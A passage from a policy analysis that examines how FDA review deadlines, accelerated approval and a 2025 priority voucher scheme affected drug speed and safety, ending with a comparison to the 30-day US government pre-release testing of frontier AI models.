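No law forces the FDA to meet these dates. But Congress has to renew the fees every five years and has linked renewal to the agency's record, so missing too many dates could cost the FDA tens of millions of dollars for staff. A decision counts as a miss whether it is one day late or six months late, so reviewers have a strong reason to finish just before the deadline and much less reason to hurry once it has passed.

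The FDA can meet its deadline for acting on an application either by approving the drug or by refusing it and listing its problems, which the company may then fix before applying again. This is presumably why approval can take longer than the deadline. According to KFF Health News, the average review took 33 months in 1991 and 19 months in 2001, when the deadline for a standard drug was 10 months.

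### More reviewers or tighter deadlines

Olson credits the user-fee programme with a 50% increase in the speed of review. But the programme brought both money and deadlines, and either could have caused the increase.

Carpenter, Chernew and Smith (2003) studied 843 applications submitted between 1977 and 2000. Review times fell by 3.3 months for every 100 additional FDA staff. At that rate, about 420 extra people would account for the whole fall in review times from 33 months to 19. The amount of money for staff seemed to matter much more than whether it came from companies or taxpayers.

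Outsourcing-Pharma's *PDUFA ''has no impact on approval times''* (2003), a report on the same research, explains that FDA staffing had also been growing rapidly for about five years before the 1992 law passed, because of increased federal funding. The researchers concluded that this growth, rather than any particular feature of the law, had made reviews faster. One of them, Mark Fendrick, recommended hiring more people to speed up the assessment of new drugs.

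That may understate what the deadlines contributed. Companies might not have agreed to pay for reviewers without a promise of faster answers, so some of the later hiring may have depended on the deadlines. Staff numbers also rose fairly steadily, which makes the effect of hiring hard to distinguish from that of anything else that gradually improved. The timing of individual approvals provides better evidence that the deadlines themselves changed what reviewers did.

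### Approvals just before the deadline

Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn examined that timing in *Drug Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), using data on new drugs from 1950 to 2005. They found that approvals bunched just before the deadlines, and that the drugs in these bunches were more likely to have safety problems later. Critics of the 1992 law had warned that it would make the FDA too dependent on drug companies' money, but according to Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008), no earlier study had effectively tracked the law's impact on safety.

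After FDA officials challenged the study, Carpenter returned to the question with new colleagues and data from more years. Their paper, *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012), covers 1,034 new drugs that the FDA approved between 1950 and 2008. For each month of a review, they estimated how likely the FDA was to approve a drug it had not yet approved, relative to a baseline. For priority drugs under the six-month deadline, this figure was about eight times as high in the sixth month as in the fourth, then fell nearly twelvefold by the eighth. There was no such peak in the sixth month before the law.

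When the review deadline for standard drugs was 12 months, approvals peaked in the twelfth month. After Congress cut the deadline to 10 months, they peaked in the tenth, although the drop after the tenth month was not statistically significant. Extra staff might speed up reviews throughout, but they would not make the peak move with the deadline.

The 2012 study compared the safety of drugs that the FDA approved in the last two months before their deadline with the safety of drugs approved at any other time. It covered 337 drugs approved between 1993 and 2007. One measure of safety was whether a drug later received a new boxed warning, a prominent safety warning on its label. The ranges in this table are 95% confidence intervals calculated from the study's standard errors.

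| Later event | Odds ratio for drugs approved near the deadline | Range |
|---|---|---|
| New boxed warning | 3.3 | 1.2 to 8.7 |
| Withdrawal for safety reasons | 6.9 | 1.5 to 32 |
| Withdrawal of a dosage form, such as one size of tablet | 1.5 | 0.8 to 2.9 |

When withdrawals are rare, an odds ratio of 6.9 means that withdrawal is roughly 6.9 times as likely. Suppose companies or the FDA withdraw 2 in 100 drugs approved at other times. The estimate then implies that they withdraw about 12 in 100 of those approved near the deadline. The range is very wide, though, from 3 in 100 to nearly 40 in 100.

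Carpenter and colleagues suspect that the damage happens in the last weeks of a review, when the FDA settles the label and may consult outside experts. The label tells doctors what dose to give and which patients should avoid the drug. In a 2003 survey by the health department's inspector general, FDA staff worried that they were rushing to finalise labels. Carpenter and colleagues also found that the agency was less likely to take a drug to an advisory committee of outside experts once it had to meet deadlines. Drugs approved near the deadline seemed less likely to have gone to a committee, but the difference was statistically significant in only one of two models.

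If this explanation is right, rushed reviews could make patients less safe even without letting more dangerous drugs through. The FDA might approve the same drugs but recommend too high a dose for one or omit a warning. The miss rate would stay the same, but harm per deployment would rise.

Another possible explanation is that the drugs themselves differ. Reviewers may approve the clearest cases early and leave the doubtful ones until the last few weeks. Carpenter and colleagues adjusted for the disease, the drug's novelty, its priority status and the company's experience, and also compared drugs that were similar on such measures. But none of these measures reflects how worried the reviewers were. The comparison group includes drugs approved after the deadline, which presumably also raised doubts, but reviewers had longer to resolve those doubts and may have received new data from the company.

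### The dispute over the data

In *Time Enough for Safety*, the FDA economists Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli replied to the 2012 study. They reported clear errors in its data and said it omitted obvious confounding variables. When they corrected the data and added variables they considered plausible, the link between deadlines and safety problems was neither robust nor statistically significant.

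The economists have their agency's record to defend, and Carpenter has an earlier finding. The rarity of drug withdrawals also helps explain the disagreement. A few hundred drugs may include only a handful of withdrawals, so reclassifying one or two of them can make a result appear or disappear. Boxed warnings are more common and should give more stable results.

Another study, summarised by Patient Care Online, supports Carpenter's side. It followed 222 drugs and biologics (medicines made from living cells or organisms) that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010. Of these, 71, or 32%, later had a safety problem. The researchers counted 61 new boxed warnings, 59 safety communications and 3 withdrawals. Problems were significantly more common among drugs approved close to the deadline, drugs approved on a surrogate endpoint and psychiatric drugs. Many of the drugs fall within the period that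 Carpenter and colleagues studied, so the two studies are not fully independent.

Several FDA researchers have questioned whether more review time would have helped. Schick, Miller and colleagues (2017), in *Evaluation of Pre-marketing Factors to Predict Post-marketing Boxed Warnings and Safety Withdrawals*, looked for signs during a review that a drug would later cause serious problems. Drugs with priority status, or with a boxed warning from the start, were more likely to cause them. Other easily quantified information generally did not help predict these problems, and the researchers concluded that reviewers might not be able to avoid them using current data. But a deadline would be most likely to affect how carefully reviewers read a file or question a proposed dose, which is hard to quantify.

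Comparisons of the years before and after 1992 also disagree. Begosh, Goldsmith and colleagues, in *Black Box Warnings and Drug Safety*, found no statistically significant difference in the rate of boxed warnings. A 2014 paper in *Health Affairs* found that boxed warnings and withdrawals both increased after approval became faster, according to an article from the consumer group behind Worst Pills, Best Pills. Better detection of side effects could raise the later figures even if the drugs were no less safe.

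An unchanged average would not rule out harm from deadlines. Suppose that 5 in 100 new drugs had serious problems before the law. After it, the FDA approves half its drugs near the deadline, and rushed reviews raise the rate among them to 8 in 100. A larger staff lowers the rate among the other half to 2 in 100. The average is still 5 in 100, so the FDA could truthfully say that approvals were as safe as before. But the same staff might have lowered the rate to 2 in 100 for all the drugs if no reviews had been rushed.

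### Rushing without a formal deadline

A drug's official deadline depends on when its company applied, and whether reviewers finish early, late or just in time depends partly on how difficult the drug is to review. The year ends on the same date for every drug. If reviewers also hurry before that date, researchers can compare drugs approved then with drugs approved at other times, with less reason to worry that the year-end drugs were harder to review.

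*Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2020) covers 3,312 US drug approvals from 1980 to 2016 and 4,871 from the European Union, Britain, Japan, China and South Korea. December accounted for 15% of the US approvals and 21% of the others, compared with the roughly 8% expected if approvals were spread evenly over the year. US regulators approved 45% more drugs in the last ten days or so of a month than in either of the earlier ten-day periods, and the pattern abroad was similar.

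Holidays had the same effect, but only where people celebrate them. US approvals rose in the week before Thanksgiving, while approvals elsewhere did not. Approvals in China, Japan and South Korea, taken together, rose before the Lunar New Year, while those in the United States and Europe did not. (Japan is an odd inclusion, since it celebrates the New Year on 1 January.)

Official targets cannot easily explain these surges. The three largest drug regulators have different targets for reviewing a standard drug: 300 days in the United States, 210 in the European Union and 360 in Japan. The FDA counts its yearly approvals up to the end of September, so a reviewer trying to raise the annual total would hurry in September. Cohen and colleagues think that reviewers like to finish pending work before a new year, a new month or a holiday.

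The drugs approved in these surges had more reported side effects. Drugs approved in December had about 20% more in both the United States and the European Union, after adjusting for the disease and the year of approval. For drugs approved at the end of a month, the estimates imply about 24% more in the United States but only 8% more in the European Union. Drugs that the FDA approved just before Thanksgiving also had more. December drugs had more reported side effects in years when regulators had approved fewer drugs before December and so had more left to do.

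The number of side-effect reports is a poor measure of a drug's danger, because a safe drug that millions of people take can produce more reports than a dangerous drug that few people take. Cohen and colleagues repeated the US analysis with data on how widely people used each drug, and the pattern remained, as it did when they counted only serious effects. They also checked whether regulators were saving their hardest cases for December, but drugs approved that month were no more novel than others and had not been under review for longer.

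Companies might also time their weakest applications to come due in December, hoping for a lenient review. To test this, Cohen and colleagues used application dates to work out when the FDA was due to decide on each drug. Drugs due in December did not have more side effects than others, and may have had slightly fewer, which is evidence against such timing.

The same result is a problem for the explanation that Cohen and colleagues prefer. If a December review makes a drug more dangerous, drugs due in December should show some of that danger, since many of them would get their decision that month, but they do not. The effect may be too diluted to detect because so many decisions come early or late. Or the drugs in the December surge may differ in some way that nobody has measured. For example, reviewers may have been unsure about them for months and finally given in.

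The study also lacks data on when regulators reject drugs, so it cannot show whether they approve a larger share of applications in December or just make more decisions of every kind. Cohen and colleagues suggest why regulators in a hurry might favour approval: agencies and the press count approvals, companies and patients protest immediately when a drug is refused, and the harm from a bad drug may take years to appear.

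By one rough estimate, rushed reviews cause at least 1,400 deaths a year in the United States and the European Union. The two regulators approve about 77 drugs each December, and a typical drug receives about 1,200 reports of side effects. A 20% increase adds about 18,500 reports, of which 7.6% concern deaths. Other assumptions raise the estimate to as many as 9,000 deaths. But a report shows only that someone suspected the drug, so even the lower figure is uncertain. The estimate also leaves out patients who benefited because a drug arrived sooner.

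One of their proposed remedies would also provide useful evidence. Regulators could hold drugs approved in late December and review them again in early January, before sales begin. If reviewers with more time often changed a dose or added a warning, that would be much stronger evidence of rushing than a difference in side effects years later. If they almost never changed anything, the agency could end the second reviews after a year or two, having delayed some drugs by a few weeks.

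These findings also suggest that abolishing the official deadlines would not end the rush, because reviewers seem to set deadlines for themselves, such as the end of the year.

### What faster access was worth

Even if deadlines make some drugs less safe, patients as a whole may gain from a shorter drug lag. In *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA*, Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008) used sales, review times and withdrawals to estimate the gains and losses from the user-fee laws.

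Philipson and colleagues estimated that faster access to drugs saved the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, and that at most 56,000 years were lost to unsafe drugs. For the second figure, they assumed that the laws had caused every safety withdrawal since they took effect and that the withdrawn drugs had helped nobody. Both assumptions exaggerate the harm, yet the lowest estimate of the gain is still two and a half times the upper limit on the loss.

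The comparison is less one-sided than it looks. Philipson and colleagues estimated in dollars what earlier sales were worth to buyers and companies, then converted the total into years of life, rather than counting patients who lived longer. Their result is therefore open to Senator Nelson's objection to Peltzman's work, that sales do not show how much good a drug does.

They also count harm only from drugs that were later withdrawn. If deadlines mostly lead to wrong doses and missing warnings, the harm will come largely from drugs that stay on the market, and it could be substantial. If each of the 1,400 deaths a year in Cohen and colleagues' lower estimate took ten years of life, the total would reach 56,000 years in four years. Those deaths are spread over two continents and the 1992 law did not cause the December rush, so subtracting one figure from the other would not be valid. Still,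 the upper limit of 56,000 years covers only harm from withdrawn drugs.

In a related estimate, the benefit and the safety cost of faster reviews are closer together. Philipson and Sun (2007), in *Is the Food and Drug Administration Safe and Effective?*, estimated the benefit at $18–31 billion and the safety cost at no more than $5.6–16.6 billion. With the lowest benefit and the highest cost, the benefit exceeds the cost by only $1.4 billion.

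On balance, the laws probably did more good than harm. But these estimates compare the whole package of fees, staff and deadlines with the earlier, slower FDA, so they do not show that the deadlines were necessary. If the FDA could have hired the same reviewers without committing to deadlines, patients might still have gained most of the faster access, and the reviews might have been less rushed.

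### The 2027 renewal and the missing staff

The FDA may soon provide evidence of what happens when review deadlines stay the same after many staff leave. *The FDA has over 1k open jobs* (Bilodeau, 2026) reports that the agency is still recovering from a mass departure of staff in 2025. The agency also lacks a permanent head, and some analysts expect this to last for the rest of President Trump's term, according to *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as 'acting' commissioner* (Gardner, 2026).

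Like the Pentagon's test office, a short-staffed FDA can either take longer or do less on each review. If two of ten reviewers leave, the other eight can still meet a ten-month deadline by spending a fifth fewer hours on each application. To spend the same number of hours, they would need twelve and a half months. An outsider who checks only whether the FDA met its deadlines would not notice the shorter reviews.

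The current fee law expires in September 2027, and the FDA cannot keep collecting the fees unless Congress passes a new one. The agency finished negotiating the terms with industry by May 2026 and published a proposal for 2028 to 2032 in August. The proposal keeps the existing review periods, according to *PDUFA VIII* by the industry group MichBio. RAPS's *This Week at FDA* suggests that the November midterm results could affect the renewal.

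The proposal would make one deadline more flexible. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Releases Proposed PDUFA VIII Commitment Letter* (2026) explains that if inspectors find problems at the factory that will make a drug, the company can ask for a meeting about its repairs, and the FDA may then extend the deadline once by three months. At present, a factory problem can lead to a refusal and a new round of review, so an extension could bring a good drug to patients sooner even though it lengthens the review. The extension would not help reviewers who need more time to settle a dose or a warning.

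The FDA would also pay an outside organisation to study how reviews go the first time a company applies, and to find ways to reduce avoidable refusals, missed dates and extensions. The stated subjects do not include later safety problems, although a study with access to the agency's records could check whether these are more common in drugs approved in the final weeks before a deadline. According to FDA minutes (2026), consumer groups at a meeting in April 2026 raised concerns about public health outcomes and asked for independent researchers to have access to data. Such access would be the best way to settle the argument between Carpenter and the FDA's economists.

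### Knowing when but not what

Akin Gump's *PDUFA VIII Pushes Forward* describes better regulatory predictability as a key objective of the 1992 user-fee law and of every renewal. The law fixed the timing of reviews but did not provide clear criteria. A company could tell its investors roughly when the FDA would decide, but not how large a benefit the reviewers would want to see. The law is therefore incomplete evidence that predictable review works, though it is sometimes cited as proof.

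Early guidance and deadlines affect safety differently. A company that knows early what it must show can run a better trial without reducing the time reviewers have. A deadline does reduce that time unless the agency also hires more reviewers. In Stern's study of medical devices, published guidance was associated with faster approval, and no deadline was needed to explain it. For drugs, hiring can explain most of the gain in speed, while the clearest effect of the deadlines was to move approvals into the final weeks before they were due.

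The proposal for 2028 includes a step towards clearer criteria. A company planning the main trial of a drug could mark the plan as a "pivotal protocol" and list the questions it needs answered before the trial begins, and the FDA would give those questions priority. Correcting a wrong choice of patients or measurements costs far less then than after thousands of people have taken part. But the FDA is short of the experienced reviewers who can answer such questions, and while they advise one company about its next trial, they still face a deadline on another company's application.

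## Drugs approved before their benefit is proved

A deadline limits how long reviewers can study the evidence. The FDA can also approve a drug on less evidence if the company agrees to supply the rest while patients are taking the drug. This route, called accelerated approval, has brought some very good drugs to patients years early. It has also kept ineffective drugs on sale for years, because companies were slow to run the later trials or the FDA was slow to act on the results.

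### Four routes with similar names

The FDA has four long-standing ways to speed up drugs for serious conditions, and the FDA acknowledges that people confuse them.

| Route | What the company gets | Change in the evidence required |
|---|---|---|
| Priority review | A target of 6 months for the decision instead of 10 | None |
| Fast track | More contact with the FDA, and the option to submit an application in parts | None |
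| Breakthrough therapy | Intensive advice for a drug that may be substantially better than existing treatments | None formally, though the advice may lead to smaller or shorter trials |
| Accelerated approval | Approval on a surrogate endpoint, with proof of benefit to follow | Yes |

Accelerated approval saves time during a drug's development. It does not change how long the FDA takes to review an application, as CenterWatch's *FDA expedites drug/biologic development and approval* explains. A trial can show within months whether tumours shrink, but may need years to show whether patients live longer. Many of the cancer drugs that get accelerated approval also get priority review.

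### Moving part of the test to after the sale

Accelerated approval has four steps:

1. The company runs a trial that measures a surrogate endpoint, which the FDA must consider reasonably likely to predict a real benefit.
2. The FDA approves the drug for a particular use, and the company starts selling it.
3. The company runs a confirmatory trial to check whether patients actually benefit.
4. If they do, the FDA converts the approval to a regular one. If they don't, or the company fails to run the trial, the FDA can withdraw the approval for that use.

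Suppose the FDA approves ten drugs this way. Eight of them help patients, two do nothing, and 1,000 patients a year take each one. During the three years of confirmatory trials, 24,000 patients get a helpful drug they would otherwise have had to wait for, and 6,000 get a useless one. Many people would accept that trade.

Now suppose the FDA takes four more years after the trial to remove the two useless drugs. Another 8,000 patients take them, and nobody benefits from the delay, because the eight good drugs would have reached the market by then anyway. If the company never runs the trial, the FDA judges the drug only on the surrogate endpoint, and has in effect permanently lowered its standard.

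### Why it worked for HIV

The FDA created the accelerated approval pathway in 1992 under pressure from patients, especially people with AIDS, who were dying while companies collected data on survival. The first HIV drugs approved this way qualified because they raised patients' counts of CD4 cells, the immune cells that the virus destroys.

CD4 count was a flawed surrogate. In the Concorde trial, which reported in 1993 and 1994, people who started the drug AZT early had higher CD4 counts than those who waited, but did not live longer. Researchers then found that the amount of virus in the blood was a better guide.

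In March 1996 the FDA approved indinavir, one of a new class of HIV drugs, 42 days after its maker applied. Less than a year later, researchers stopped a trial of 1,156 patients early because the drug's benefit was clear. About 6% of those who took indinavir with two older drugs had developed AIDS or died, compared with 11% of those who took only the older drugs. US deaths from AIDS fell by more than half between 1995 and 1997, largely because of such combinations. Many more people would have died if approval had taken even one more year.

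HIV suited the pathway unusually well because untreated patients fell ill so quickly that trials could confirm a benefit within months, and because researchers kept checking their surrogate measures against illness and death. Few other diseases meet both conditions.

### The record for cancer drugs

Cancer drugs accounted for more than 80% of accelerated approvals between 2010 and 2020. Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff (2024), in *Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval*, followed those granted since 2013. HealthDay's *AACR* reports that, of the 46 approvals with more than five years of follow-up, the FDA had converted 63% to regular approval, 22% had ended in withdrawal, and 15% were still unresolved after a median of 6.3 years. But confirmatory trials had shown that patients lived longer or better for only 43% of the 46, so the FDA must have converted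 at least about a fifth without such proof.

A confirmatory trial may measure another surrogate. *Spending by the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services* covers 38 drugs that received accelerated approval from 2012 to 2017. For 61% of them, every confirmatory trial used a surrogate as its main measure.

This practice has a reasonable defence. When patients in a trial's comparison group get worse, doctors often switch them to the new drug, which can hide its effect on survival. So a drug without a proven survival benefit may still have one. But if the second trial again measures only tumours, it leaves open the question that the FDA postponed when it approved the drug.

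*Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* (Naci, Shahzad and colleagues, 2025) examines 90 uses of cancer drugs that received accelerated approval from 2012 to 2020. It estimates that about 179,000 people on Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people, took the drugs before the FDA converted the approvals to regular ones or withdrew them. Of these patients, 45% took a drug for a use in which it prolonged life, and 17% took one for a use that later lost its approval.

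The drugs added an estimated 76,000 years of life, or about five months per patient on average. Three of the 90 approvals, one for melanoma and two for lung cancer, produced 68% of the gain. Medicare spent an extra $263,000 for each year of life gained. For breast cancer, the figure was $4.5 million.

These figures come from a model that applies survival results from trials to Medicare patients, who are often older and frailer than people in trials, so the true gain may be smaller. The model also leaves out any improvement in quality of life. Even so, the figures are good evidence that early access to a few drugs greatly benefited patients. Waiting for proof would have delayed those drugs too, since nobody could be sure in advance which ones they were.

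### How long confirmation takes

Tibau, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines*, examined all 166 accelerated approvals of cancer drugs from 1992 to 2022. By August 2024, the FDA had converted 102 to full approval, 30 had been withdrawn, and 34 were still open. Conversion took a median of 3.1 years and withdrawal 3.8 years. Both figures leave out the 34 open cases, so they probably understate how long patients wait for an answer.

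Conversion to full approval took 2.8 years when the confirmatory trial was already running at the time the drug was first approved, and 5.6 years when it was not. Starting the trial early must account for some of the difference. But companies may also start trials sooner when they are confident in a drug, in which case forcing a reluctant company to start early would save less time than these figures suggest.

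Drugs that prolonged life took 2.2 years to convert to full approval, compared with 3.7 years for the others. A large benefit shows up sooner in a trial, and companies have a strong incentive to report good results quickly. Tibau and colleagues conclude that doctors and patients should treat a long delay as a warning sign.

### Makena and the failed trial

Makena was an injection meant to prevent premature birth. The FDA approved it in 2011 based on a trial of 463 women who had previously given birth early. Of those who received the drug, 37% delivered before 37 weeks, compared with 55% of those on a placebo. The FDA accepted fewer early births as a surrogate for healthier babies.

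Results from the confirmatory trial of Makena, which included about 1,700 women, came out in 2019. They showed no significant difference in early births or in the babies' health. FDA staff proposed withdrawing the drug's approval in 2020, the company demanded a hearing, and the agency withdrew it in April 2023. By then Makena had been on the market for 12 years, including four after the trial had failed.

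Approval had also made the trial harder to run. American doctors were already recommending the drug, and few of their patients wanted to risk getting a placebo, so researchers recruited most of the women in Russia and Ukraine. The company later defended the approval by arguing that these women had been at lower risk than American patients, and that the result did not settle whether the drug worked in the United States.

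### Aducanumab and the change of test

The drug company Biogen stopped two large trials of aducanumab, a treatment for Alzheimer's disease, in March 2019 because an early analysis indicated that they would fail. After more data came in, patients on a high dose appeared to decline slightly more slowly in one trial, but there was still no benefit in the other. In November 2020 the FDA asked 11 outside advisers whether the favourable trial could serve as the main evidence that the drug worked. Ten voted no and one was uncertain.

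The FDA approved aducanumab in June 2021 because it cleared amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brains of people with Alzheimer's. Three of the agency's advisers resigned. The agency had changed its standard for approval after the results were in, which helped Biogen, the drug's maker, but made the rules less clear for everyone else. Scans also showed swelling or bleeding in the brains of about 40% of patients on the high dose.

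Biogen had until about 2030 to report a confirmatory trial but never finished it. In practice, Medicare rather than the regulator stopped the drug's use, by deciding in 2022 to pay for it only for people in clinical trials. Sales stayed tiny, and Biogen gave the drug up in 2024.

Amyloid turned out to have some value as a surrogate. Lecanemab, a later drug that also clears it, modestly slowed decline in a large trial. The FDA gave lecanemab accelerated approval in January 2023 and was able to grant regular approval six months later because the confirmatory trial had already finished. It is still unknown whether aducanumab helped anyone.

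### The 2022 reform

Congress tightened the pathway in December 2022. The FDA can now require a confirmatory trial to be under way before it approves a drug, or to start within a set time after approval. Companies must report progress every six months instead of once a year, and they break the law if they do not pursue the trial diligently. A quicker procedure replaced the formal hearing that had helped to keep Makena on sale.

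The agency first used the new procedure against Pepaxto, a blood cancer drug. It proposed withdrawal in July 2023 and completed it seven months later, in February 2024. The same stage took two and a half years for Makena. But Pepaxto was an easy case, because its maker had stopped selling it in the United States in 2021, after a trial suggested that patients taking the drug might be dying sooner.

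The FDA approved Elevidys, a gene therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, in June 2023 while its confirmatory trial was running, as the reform intended. That October the trial missed its main goal. In June 2024 a senior official overruled the agency's reviewers and extended the approval to patients who could no longer walk. Two of these patients died of liver failure in 2025, and the FDA removed the group from the approved use later that year. The company had run the trial on time, but this did not protect these patients because the approval was extended despite the result.

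Nobody can yet measure the reform's overall effect. Tibau and colleagues' data cover approvals only through 2022, and results from many trials of later drugs are not yet available.

### The priority voucher

In June 2025 Marty Makary, then FDA commissioner, announced the Commissioner's National Priority Voucher, which promised some companies a decision on their drugs in one to two months. Officially, the voucher changes only the speed of review. According to FDA's *Commissioner's National Priority Voucher (CNPV) Pilot Program*, the chosen drugs must meet the same requirements as any other, though the agency can also grant them accelerated approval if they qualify.

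The promised one or two months cover only the review itself. FDA's *FAQs* describe two earlier steps, about 60 days in which the company submits material in advance and then a short check that the application is complete. From the first submission, the process takes at least three or four months.

A drug could qualify by addressing a public health crisis, offering an innovative treatment, meeting a large unmet need, moving manufacturing to the United States, or making medicine more affordable. Public Citizen, a consumer group that wants the programme ended, objects in its *Comments to the FDA about the Commissioner’s National Priority Voucher Pilot Program* that where a company makes a drug does not make it safer or more effective.

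A council of senior officials, chaired by the commissioner, selected the drugs. Companies could apply with a 350-word statement, and Makary said that career staff would nominate drugs. But Perrone (2026) reports in *FDA's new expedited drug program raises legal questions and concerns* that senior officials increasingly chose the drugs themselves, sometimes without telling the reviewers. Staff had to rush vouchers through for Eli Lilly and Novo Nordisk before a White House announcement that the two companies would cut the prices of their obesity drugs.

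McGovern (2026) reports in *FDA Reportedly Shelves Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Program* that by November 2026 the FDA had awarded 22 vouchers and approved 12 of the drugs, several of them at least eight months ahead of the usual schedule. The approved drugs include Lilly's weight-loss pill, the first gene therapy for a genetic form of hearing loss, and a cholesterol pill from Merck.

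The vouchers do not account for all of that speed. Ryan Conrad, a former FDA official, told Axios' *FDA chief's bid to speed drug reviews hits turbulence* (2026) that some of the applications concerned new uses of existing drugs and would probably have taken less than ten months anyway. Perrone reports that staff picked some early candidates because they could vet them quickly. Janet Woodcock, a former head of the FDA's drug centre, also warned in Bloomberg Law's *Former FDA drug chief warns about focus on speed in voucher plan* that the scheme probably penalised every other application before the agency.

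### What reviewers, courts and Congress made of it

Perrone reports that two senior FDA officials declined to sign approvals under the programme because they doubted its legality. When reviewers of Lilly's pill pointed out gaps in the application, a senior official told them they could overlook the regulations if the science was sound. Peter Stein, who ran the FDA's Office of New Drugs until 2025, called a two-month review an unreasonable expectation (Eglovitch, 2026, *DIA*).

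The FDA approved indinavir in 42 days, so Aaron Kesselheim of Harvard Medical School went too far when he told Perrone that the voucher programme's short reviews had no scientific precedent. But indinavir was a single urgent drug for a closely studied disease. The programme applied a similar timetable to treatments for obesity, deafness and infertility, after a fifth of the drug centre's staff had left within a year.

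The reviewers did not always give way. In January 2026 Reuters reported that they had delayed decisions on two drugs, one because of questions about its trial data and the other because of side effects and a death. The FDA rejected the first, bitopertin, the following month. Holly Fernandez Lynch, a health policy professor, called the delays "a very good sign". The delays suggest that the FDA could still refuse a drug, partly because it took longer than its own target for a decision.

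Accounts differ on who made the final decisions. The FDA says that its council only advised and that the usual centres decided. Perrone's sources said in January that senior leaders voted and staff reviewers did not.

Senior officials could also slow a drug down. Public Citizen cites a report that the head of the drug centre repeatedly overruled career staff on Tzield, the second of the delayed drugs, and helped to block its approval. Tzield's maker, Sanofi, asked to leave the programme, according to BioSpace's *Stakeholders want Makary's voucher program paused*.

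No court appears to have ruled on the vouchers. The Petrie-Flom Center's *Hazards Ahead for FDA’s Drug Review Process* (2026), by the former FDA official Grail Sipes, describes possible lawsuits. A company could claim that a rival received a voucher on undefined grounds, or an injured patient could argue that a hurried review left a danger off the label. Sipes thinks the programme disrupted a system whose timing had been fairly predictable.

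Congress never authorised the voucher programme. Representative Frank Pallone and Senator Bernie Sanders wrote to Makary in late 2025 that it would enable corruption and that its timelines were "absurdly short". The Democrats won both houses in November 2026, and pharmaphorum's *Are Makary's priority review vouchers about to be canned?* (2026) reports speculation that they will investigate the programme.

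Little of the voucher scheme may remain. The FDA has awarded no new vouchers since Makary left in May 2026, and McGovern relays a Reuters report that the agency has shelved the scheme, which the health department denies. Career scientists again set the timelines for the nine drugs still in the scheme. The voucher is therefore a poor example of predictable review. It offered fixed timing without clear entry criteria, and Dan Troy, a former FDA chief counsel, asked whether a company would make five-year plans on the basis of "essentially a press release". Drug development takes so long that a company starting in 2025 could not count on the offer lasting.

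It is still unknown whether the quick approvals were safe, because the oldest is less than a year old. Public Citizen cites a finding that drugs from the FDA's older expedited routes had a 48% higher rate of safety-related label changes than other drugs. That is a reason to watch the voucher drugs closely, but the figure combines routes that shorten the review with one that requires less evidence, and the sicker patients who take such drugs may have more complications anyway.

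### Withdrawing what people already use

Conditional approval maintains the standard of evidence only if regulators can enforce the condition after the product is on sale. Judging by Makena, a company should enrol patients in the confirmatory trial before sales begin, while they still have a reason to join. The trial must also measure outcomes patients care about, or its results will have the same weakness as the surrogate evidence.

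Withdrawing a drug's approval is much harder than refusing it, even when the trial results are clear, because a drug on the market has patients who believe it is helping them, doctors who prescribed it, and a company with revenue to spend on its defence. In 2011 women with breast cancer pleaded with the FDA to keep its approval of Avastin for their disease, although later trials had not shown that it prolonged life. Some of them may have been right about their own cases, but there is no way to tell from a trial which ones, and patients killed by the side effects could not testify. The agency withdrew approval for that use, but Medicare said it would go on paying for it.

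Regulators could make it easier to end approvals for drugs with unconfirmed benefits by having those approvals expire unless renewed. In the United States, an accelerated approval stays in force until the FDA ends it, so the company keeps earning money from the drug during any delay. The European Union's conditional approvals last one year and lapse unless the regulator renews them. Insurers could add pressure by paying less for a drug until its maker has confirmed the benefit.

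An expiry date might force a good drug for a rare disease off the market because there were too few patients to finish a trial in time. The regulator would need the power to grant extensions, and companies would then push for them as hard as they now resist withdrawal.

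## Whether testing before release has sped up or delayed AI models

Safety concerns held up at least six leading AI models in 2026, usually for weeks or a couple of months. Developers chose to hold back three, and the US government restricted the other three in June without publishing its criteria. New safeguards let one company sell the public a kind of model it had previously withheld. There is no good evidence yet that a government test has led to an earlier release.

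### The 30-day window

A US developer can still legally release a frontier AI model without a regulator's approval. In June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which created a voluntary review of how well the most advanced models can hack. Under the text, published as the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the review has four steps:

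1. Government agencies build a classified set of tests and decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer can ask whether a model it is working on meets that threshold. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), a US intelligence agency, decides.
3. The developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to other "trusted partners".
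4. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

The order adds that nothing in this part of it authorises a compulsory licence or permit for new models.

The 30-day window was a compromise. According to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a draft from May allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14. The public can still wait longer than 30 days for a model. Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* points out that the public usually gets a model only after the trusted partners have had it, and the order sets no limit on that phase. The order also gives the NSA no deadline for deciding whether a model is covered.

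Suppose the NSA takes 10 days to classify a finished model, the government tests it for 30 days, and trusted partners then use it for three weeks. The public gets the model 61 days after the developer finished it, and 31 of those days fall outside the 30-day testing window. The order would cause less than 61 days of delay, though, if the developer wanted a partner phase anyway or needed the time for its own safety work.

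The second step resembles the early advice that the FDA gives drug companies, because a developer can get an answer about its own model before finishing it. Other developers learn nothing from that answer. In *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch its mistakes. There are also no published criteria for becoming a trusted partner. Liu proposes that government-funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess the standards, and that the National Institute of Standards and Technology publish criteria for partners. Liu accepts that another assessor would add time.

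The risk that developers will game the tests may justify keeping some details secret, but it does not explain why the general requirements for release are secret too.

### Rules that only some developers have read

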